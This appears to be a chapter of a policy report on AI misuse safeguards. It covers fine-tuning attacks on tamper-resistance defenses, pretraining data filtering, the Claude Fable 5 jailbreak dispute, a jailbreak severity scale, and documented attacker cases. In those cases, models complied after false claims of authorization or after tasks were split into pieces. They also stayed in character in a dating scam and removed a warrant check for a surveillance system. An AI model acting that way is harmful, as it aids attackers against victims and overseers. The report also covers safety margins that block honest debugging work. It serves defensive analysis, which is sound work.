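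The figures in the table count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack got an answer. This overstates how often a single attempt works, but ten variants, chosen in advance using other requests, achieved on average about 85% of the success rate of all 96.

Kuo and colleagues offer a partial remedy called ART, which simulates the simpler attack during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. In the second experiment, ART cut the success rate of the simpler attack from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Against a model with both TAR and ART, the simpler attack succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43% of the time. The researchers conclude that attackers will keep getting past defenses that suppress answers but leave the knowledge in the model. They want developers to remove the knowledge and testers to try simpler attacks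 as well as fine-tuning.

Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their tests measured whether a model complied, which is easier than giving an answer that would help a criminal. But nobody has shown that safeguards are harder to remove from a larger model. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, developers can at most make tampering burdensome, so a defense is best measured by how much it adds to T.

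### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched the pretraining text for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.

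In the strict version of the method, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filters and one without.

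The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

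The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text related to threats. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 updates to their weights and 300 million tokens, whereas attackers had undone earlier defenses within a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, so filtering also guards against accidental tampering. The same Wikipedia text quickly disabled the main rival defense.

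The 10,000-step run took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could manage 100 steps could probably manage thousands more. They expect the training data to be the greater obstacle. An earlier team spent over $200,000 on the data and tests used in this experiment, which cover several kinds of weapon, and O'Brien's team thinks an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts.

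If so, a novice can't undo filtering without help. Removing refusals takes a little computing and almost no knowledge of biology, but restoring missing biology takes someone who knows which texts to collect, and an expert who knows that has less need of the model. Filtering also raises J, since no jailbreak can extract facts that the model never learned. But if one expert restored the knowledge and published the resulting model, every novice could download it.

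### The limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, but they did badly when the researchers added circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

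The researchers argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right passage can read it. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice with a pile of technical papers, who may need a model to explain them and work out which parts apply. Many agents can now also search for the papers.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A developer could leave the sensitive material out of training, keep it in a separate library and let the model consult the library only when working for vetted users. Greenblatt's proposal for biology had much the same aim but required a second model trained on the missing data.

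The experiment also provides little evidence about much larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters, and a model of that size might work out some missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some narrower topics, and that a filter OpenAI applied to its open-weight gpt-oss models proved ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a failure came from the method or from how it was carried out.

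O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching models falsehoods would strengthen the filtering, but it did not. They had Claude rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and mixed these into the training data, and the models often did better on the test questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Facts are easier to remove than skills

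Filtering seems to work best on precise facts, which appear in only a few documents. Two other groups filtered out toxic text and found that doing so sometimes made their models easier to attack with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn it without any particular set of documents.

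Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that skills such as hacking are also hard to leave out of a model. AsiaOne reports that, besides filtering the training data, the company removed cyberattack material from the simulated environments in which the model practiced tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model still scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version that had seen the material and 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

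Removing the cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 48 points without that material, compared with 57 points with it, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from something else. The most likely source is general training in programming, because fixing a flaw requires understanding the same mistake that an attacker exploits.

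This was only a partial test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal probably didn't affect whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. A company that filtered from the start of pretraining might do better, though it would have to decide how much ordinary security knowledge to give up.

The removal also did little to prevent an attacker's easiest option, which was to switch to another open model. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

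### Testing the worst version before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards, and tried to build the most dangerous version themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat, for which they let it browse the web, and on hacking challenges like those in security competitions.

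They then compared the altered gpt-oss with existing models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test directly estimates how much capability a model could add, whether or not its safeguards last. If the most dangerous version of the model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download, its safeguards make little difference to serious misuse. If it adds a great deal, the developer can keep the weights private, which protects against misuse much better than any refusal.

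One difficulty is that each release changes the baseline for comparison. Suppose ten companies in turn publish a model 5% more useful to attackers than the last, and each calls the difference marginal. The tenth model will be 63% more useful than the model that preceded the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of cyber capability has the same weakness, since the frontier keeps moving. A fixed limit on what a model may do in the wrong hands would prevent this gradual increase, but it might stop a company from publishing a model no more dangerous than one its competitors had already released.

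The developer's own attack also gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a modified model could be. OpenAI's researchers had more computing power and expertise than most criminals, but people who download the weights have years to improve on the researchers' methods and can add better tools than existed at the model's release. A cautious developer would therefore want the most dangerous version it could build to fall well short of the level of danger it considered unacceptable. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it through a controlled service while the model can still be withdrawn.

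### What input robustness still does for open-weight models

Many people use an open-weight model through a hosted copy, which may run on the developer's own site, with a cloud provider or inside another company's product. They can't change that copy's weights, so they can attack it only through its inputs, as with a closed model. If the operator is honest and leaves the safeguards in place, input robustness protects the operator and its other users.

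A shop that uses an open-weight model for customer service, for example, doesn't want strangers using it to write malware at the shop's expense. A school doesn't want pupils to copy a prompt from social media and get instructions for hurting themselves. Neither is likely to have a team that can build classifiers, so the model's built-in jailbreak resistance may be most of their protection. Honest users also depend on this resistance when an agent reads a web page or an email, because the stranger who wrote the text can't change the weights of the copy that reads it.

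Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4-Pro through the company's own hosted service. DeepSeek can block a jailbreak there, but every other operator has to block it separately, and it will keep working wherever an operator doesn't. Robustness built in before release therefore matters more to these operators than it would if the developer could fix their copies later.

Zhou and colleagues note that customers who use a model through a reseller, rather than the original provider, have no built-in way to check which model is answering. A business that chose a model for its safeguards could be using an altered copy without knowing it.

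Better safeguards on hosted copies may also hinder novices who want to misuse a model that is too large to run at home. They would have to find a careless host, rent machines to run the model on, or settle for a smaller model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. This obstacle is modest, and its size depends on the least careful host, because novices can try other hosts when one refuses.

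## How much a jailbreak adds: the dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest AI models in the world, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak provided no capability gain, because attackers could get the same results from weaker models, including one that anybody can download. The government never publicly answered that argument, and it kept the restrictions until Anthropic blocked the jailbreak.

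### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection. On Thursday evening, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

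Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it needs a license. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

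Anthropic's technical staff then negotiated with officials in Washington. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic and its supporters argued

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, a request to repair code led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, known flaws. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On June 30, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration.

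Anthropic is the only public source for this comparison, and it did not say how often each model succeeded. Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but one that finds it in 19 of 20 attempts would be far more useful to someone searching thousands of programs than one that finds it in 1 of 20.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appeared to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, which Anthropic gave her to review. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered the model's behavior ordinary defensive work and argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

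*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic made the more limited argument that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model, but that the jailbreak had not unlocked those abilities. If the signatories were right, Fable 5 had little need for such strict cybersecurity safeguards.

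### What the government and Amazon said

The government gave several reasons but published little evidence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had already gained access, but Semafor could not establish where the White House got its information. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspected access with the company.

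The White House adviser David Sacks put more weight on Anthropic's response. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to take the model down and no details of the threat. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had also consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

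In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that there had been no interagency review, and said assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing center. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

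Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It is a major investor in Anthropic and develops competing models, so its motives are hard to judge.

The two sides may disagree partly because they measured different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced. An administration official instead judged the model behind the safeguards, telling Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Someone who takes that view could worry about even a harmless bypass found two days after release, because a worse one might follow.

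This worry had some basis. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic mentioned a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute in its own documentation for Fable 5. The institute developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count this one as universal. If officials were relying on such evidence, they had a better case than Amazon's example alone gave them, but they did not make it publicly.

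### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier can't measure danger exactly, so a harmful request may look slightly safer than it is. If the classifier allows only requests that look clearly safe, it will catch more of these harmful requests but also block more honest users.

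Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; testing a company's defenses by breaking in; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
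| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; secure programming; fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, though the margin will block some by mistake |

The same request to search a program for flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what other models could find in it. Anthropic therefore has to revise the boundary as those models improve. The classifier also has to predict how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

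Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock in these categories. A minor jailbreak gets through a blocked request that is within the safety margin and so very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, to be minor.

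A larger safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives testers more blocks to get past and can increase the number of jailbreaks they report. Suppose one model blocks 100 kinds of harmful request and 900 kinds of harmless request, while another blocks only the 100 harmful kinds. If testers get past 1% of the blocks on each, they will report ten jailbreaks of the first model and one of the second, although each gave one harmful answer. A government that suspends a model over any jailbreak therefore gives developers a reason to reduce their safety margins. Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak only because Fable 5 blocked a task that, according to Anthropic, other models performed on request.

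### The fix and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique. The company says any answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

As with biology questions, requests that the classifier blocks go to a weaker model, here Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was among the models that could identify the same flaws, so by the company's own evidence, the fix would barely inconvenience an attacker looking for them.

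Honest programmers were affected more, because the classifier wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging requests. Anthropic did not say how many false positives there were, but when attackers are rare, even a low error rate means many honest requests are flagged for each attacker's request caught. Suppose one debugging request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then divert about 100 honest requests for every attacker's request it catches.

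In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that routine debugging is the daily work of defense and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic could narrow the margin again, as it did for biology in August. Until it does, the users who lose most are those whose software has flaws that Fable 5 could fix but Opus 4.8 couldn't.

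### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

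- **Capability gain (G):** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth (B):** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that helps with only a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization (W):** how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
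- **Discoverability (D):** how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

If G = 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the level depends on the sum

S = G + B + W + D.

Reviewers can't lower the resulting level, but they might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or became more dangerous when combined with other jailbreaks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces an example attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

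Anthropic illustrates capability gain (G) with Log4Shell, a flaw in a program that many other programs use to record their activity. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's machines, so its disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to install fixes. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it, G would have been high because no other tool could have done this. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, but reviewers could raise its level because the affected software was so widely used. If a model produced the same output today, G would be 0 because every scanner detects the flaw, and the scoring would stop there, however easy the jailbreak was to find and use.

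Amazon's technique shows how much that rule matters. It was simple, and newspapers described it within days, so it would presumably score high for discoverability. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, G is 0 and the technique is rated CJS-0.

### Who sets the baseline, and how fast it moves

Anthropic's comparison included closed models such as GPT-5.5, which are less reliable for an attacker than a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7. Including them made no difference here, because Anthropic reported the same result for Kimi. It could matter a great deal if one jailbreak worked on every leading closed model, because each developer could then claim that its own model added nothing to what the others provided. To avoid this, reviewers should count only what attackers could get without using the same jailbreak.

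0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak as more serious the more vendors and models it works on. The share of tested vendors whose models are affected makes up 25% of the score, and the share of tested models affected makes up 15%. A technique that works on all of them therefore gets at least 4 points out of 10, whatever it unlocks. This is a sensible way to decide how many companies to warn, but the score also stays high when the technique gives attackers nothing new.

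The baseline can change within months. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that an advanced capability today may later become common defensive practice. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5 in June would have scored near the top for capability gain. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of the UK institute's simulated networks, so the same jailbreak would have scored close to zero for attacks on similar networks. Severity ratings therefore need a date and regular revision.

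The score can fall to zero while the danger remains. Log4Shell scores zero today partly because defenders know about it and can find it. In the Kimi example, the score falls because attackers have another way to do the same damage. Fixing the jailbreak would be pointless in both cases, but in the Kimi example the people who run vulnerable systems would have to act urgently.

### Whether small gains add up

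A gain that looks negligible for one task can matter over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in one of the UK institute's simulations, and a freely available model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and every one must succeed, the model would complete the attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). A jailbroken model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete it about 52% of the time (0.98³²). A reviewer who compared the two models on single steps might well give the jailbreak a zero, even though it nearly triples the attacker's chance of success.

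Reviewers should therefore compare the models on whole attacks as well. CNAS proposes a rating system with a separate axis for "depth", which measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a long conversation or throughout an extended agentic task. Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise the level when several jailbreaks are worse together, but this won't help if each one has already scored zero and nobody looks at them again.

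### Developers grading their own jailbreaks

A developer that rates its own jailbreaks has a conflict of interest, because a low rating could keep its product on sale. When the controls arrived, Anthropic had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Reviewers can't lower a calculated level, which limits self-serving exceptions afterward, but the developer still chooses the capability-gain score, and a score of zero ends the process.

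The definition of a jailbreak is also open to dispute. Responding to a separate claim about Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition would exclude the jailbreaks that Anthropic's own classification calls minor.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that companies rating their own models will face the same doubts as software vendors rating their own flaws. It would prefer ratings from an independent organization such as OWASP, a software security group, although the newsletter's writer is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project. It also warns against relying on a single severity score. For years, federal agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws using a score that ignored whether anyone was exploiting them. Similarly, a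 jailbreak could get the same rating whether it was used on a shop's chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, which would provide the independent comparison that was missing in June. But the government had already clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the order, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute. Government testers would be more convincing if they published their comparison and let the developer reply. Amazon's example would have been fairly safe to publish, since it used known flaws and flaws planted for the test.

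### Robustness as a condition of sale

Anthropic had to block the jailbreak before it could bring Fable 5 back, regardless of how much the jailbreak helped attackers. While the models were offline, WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reported that Fable 5's return would probably depend on Anthropic fully resolving the government's concerns about jailbreaks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

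The legal basis for this power is uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models remotely, and that the regulations don't cover remote access. But even a company that expects to win in court may lose weeks of sales first. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

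This gives developers a commercial reason to improve input robustness even where it has no effect on attackers. Suppose a suspension would cost a company $100 million, and a stronger classifier would reduce the chance of one from 10% to 5%. The company could reasonably spend up to $5 million on that classifier even if every attacker could download an equally useful model. Moussouris thinks every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar treatment. The order did not affect Kimi K2.7, and anyone who had downloaded it could still use it throughout the suspension.

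## What documented attackers did

The attackers whose methods are publicly known rarely used the kind of jailbreak that testers spend hours or days developing. Most lied about why they wanted help, split their work into pieces that looked harmless, or asked for things a model had little reason to refuse. Many also used other people's accounts.

### A hacker who claimed to have permission

The most detailed record comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. A hacker had carelessly copied AI coding agents onto a server he had broken into, and the server's owner saved his files before removing them. Security researchers could then read more than 1,000 of his sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including his prompts and the models' reasoning. The files documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

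Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine of the attacker's requests as policy violations, and GPT-5.2-Codex flagged one. He used Codex much less, so the lower count doesn't mean it was more permissive. He told the models he was running an authorized security test. When one objected, he usually got it to comply by asking again in milder words and repeating the claim.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the models' objections came late, when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often recognized that an honest security test wouldn't include this. He eventually got a list of suggestions anyway, though nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

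He only had to write one sentence claiming permission, so J, the effort a jailbreak takes, was close to zero. Making Opus 4.5 ten times harder to break by technical means would not have slowed him down. To stop him, the developer would have had to refuse this kind of work to everyone it had not vetted, as Anthropic later did with the riskiest cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. Input robustness matters only under such a policy, where a claim of permission no longer works and the attacker has to find a prompt that gets past the classifiers.

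The policy hinders defenders, who make the same requests for legitimate reasons. Claude blocked the OALABS researchers several times while they were building a tool to analyze the hacker's logs. One of them argued against stricter refusals and thought a less restricted model, such as Kimi, could probably have done the hacker's work. Uren drew a similar conclusion from the case.

The hacker was using a stolen copy of Claude that had belonged to a software developer, whose server someone had broken into in February, so banning the account would have punished the developer. The hacker also had several other stolen copies in storage and could have carried on after a ban.

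### Governments' hackers told similar lies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes with high confidence worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

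The group told Claude that its members worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing, and it divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic calls this jailbreaking, and it fits the broad definition, since the group got Claude to do what its safeguards should have blocked. But it has little in common with the 27 hours of expert work that testers needed to break Anthropic's original classifiers.

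An attacker can give the model a false reason for a request, or hide the reason by splitting the task into pieces. If each piece is harmless by itself, a classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't detect the attack, however well it resists adversarial wording. To detect it, the developer has to look at the exchanges together.

One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, allows a rough comparison between openly malicious requests and work split into smaller pieces. An Iranian attacker used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the attacker spread the work over smaller tasks and later sessions. A group in northern Yemen also hid its purpose and split its work to get help with guidance software for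 rockets. Claude blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

Google has seen similar pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how APT31, a Chinese hacking group, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool while it planned tests of specific American targets. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes another group that told Gemini to act as a security expert while it looked for flaws in internet routers. A third group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week throughout its operations, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules.

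### What less careful criminals left behind

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on prompt logs and other files that many attackers accidentally exposed. The researchers found no sophisticated attempts to trick a model. Usually the attacker just claimed to own the system, or to be taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty program, in which companies pay people who report flaws.

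A Chinese-speaking attacker, for example, described work on live services as a contest. The targets included surveillance cameras. The AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions for the attacker and found recordings that anyone could access without an account.

Safeguards were inconsistent even for the same person. A Portuguese-speaking user asked for help attacking a company's website, and the model demanded written authorization. In other conversations, the same user said they owned a site and got help with password attacks. One attack tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding the right one.

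Refusals also came too late. A novice asked for a program to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defenses. The model wrote a basic version before it began to object as signs of an attack accumulated, including nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that the novice apparently controlled.

Cisco Talos found that attackers' existing skills largely determined what they achieved. Experts used AI to find new flaws and build large attack systems, while novices made crude tools they couldn't improve. In these cases, a lack of skill seems to have limited novices more than the safeguards did. But attackers' lack of skill is poor protection, because the hacker in the OALABS case also had little skill and still got into 14 companies.

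### Requests with nothing to refuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that many attackers never have to ask for anything forbidden, and several of Anthropic's cases support this. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised their users as real people. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the person might be harmed, but it stayed in character.

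In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design and program a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards. Claude removed a check for a warrant at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't affect the finished system, which runs on other models on local computers.

Biology has the same problem. One user had Claude Opus 5 write, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone strengthen one. Anthropic does not claim the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. It concluded that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities.

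OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly lists case studies of scams and covert influence operations. As with phishing, a refusal doesn't make these much harder to carry out.

### What happened when a safeguard held

Some attackers changed models after a firm refusal. In the Cisco Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. After a long argument with a model that kept refusing, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. At least one attack yielded a database with details of more than 1,300 users.

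A platform that gave virologists covert access to American models automatically sent refused requests to another company's model. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's developer was back within days and began sending biology questions straight to more permissive models.

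These attackers took the easiest route, as the formula predicts, so the safeguard helped only to the extent that the other model was worse or harder to use.

That help can be substantial. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. Because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help, far less than its best models could have given. It can't tell whether the researcher got better help from another company.

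Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy Fable's abilities. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only a little over two of those nine months, and the public never had access to Mythos 5.

### Stolen accounts

Customers need an API key to use a model through their own software. The key is a secret code that identifies the account to charge. Criminals steal these keys from websites, apps and public code so they can use the model at the owner's expense and make their activity look like the owner's.

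A French-speaking political activist attacked European parties and media organizations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers in the Cisco Talos study also seemed to be using hacked company accounts.

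An ordinary stolen account doesn't switch off a model's safeguards, so the attacker still needs a pretext or a jailbreak for requests the model would refuse. A trusted-access account is more useful to an attacker, and Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programs and companies that supply or test AI.

The table sorts the main cases by how the attackers got a model to help and whose access they used.

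| Attacker | How they got help | Access | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker who breached 14 companies | False pretext | Stolen copy of a developer's Claude agent | OALABS Research |
| Chinese state group, 2025 | False pretext; split tasks | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Anthropic |
| APT31 | False pretext | Access that Google later disabled | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Iranian malware developer | Split tasks; a few plain requests | Free accounts | Anthropic |
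| Rocket developers in Yemen | Hidden purpose; split tasks | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Anthropic |
| Dating-app company | Plain requests | Resold access | Anthropic |
| Political activist | Requests to build and run attack tools | Stolen API keys | Anthropic |
| Attacker of Telegram apps | Uncensored model, after a refusal | Not reported | Cisco Talos |

Criminals also buy jailbreaks. Google's February report describes Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to run its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Buyers of such a service share the cost of finding each jailbreak.

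### Terrorism

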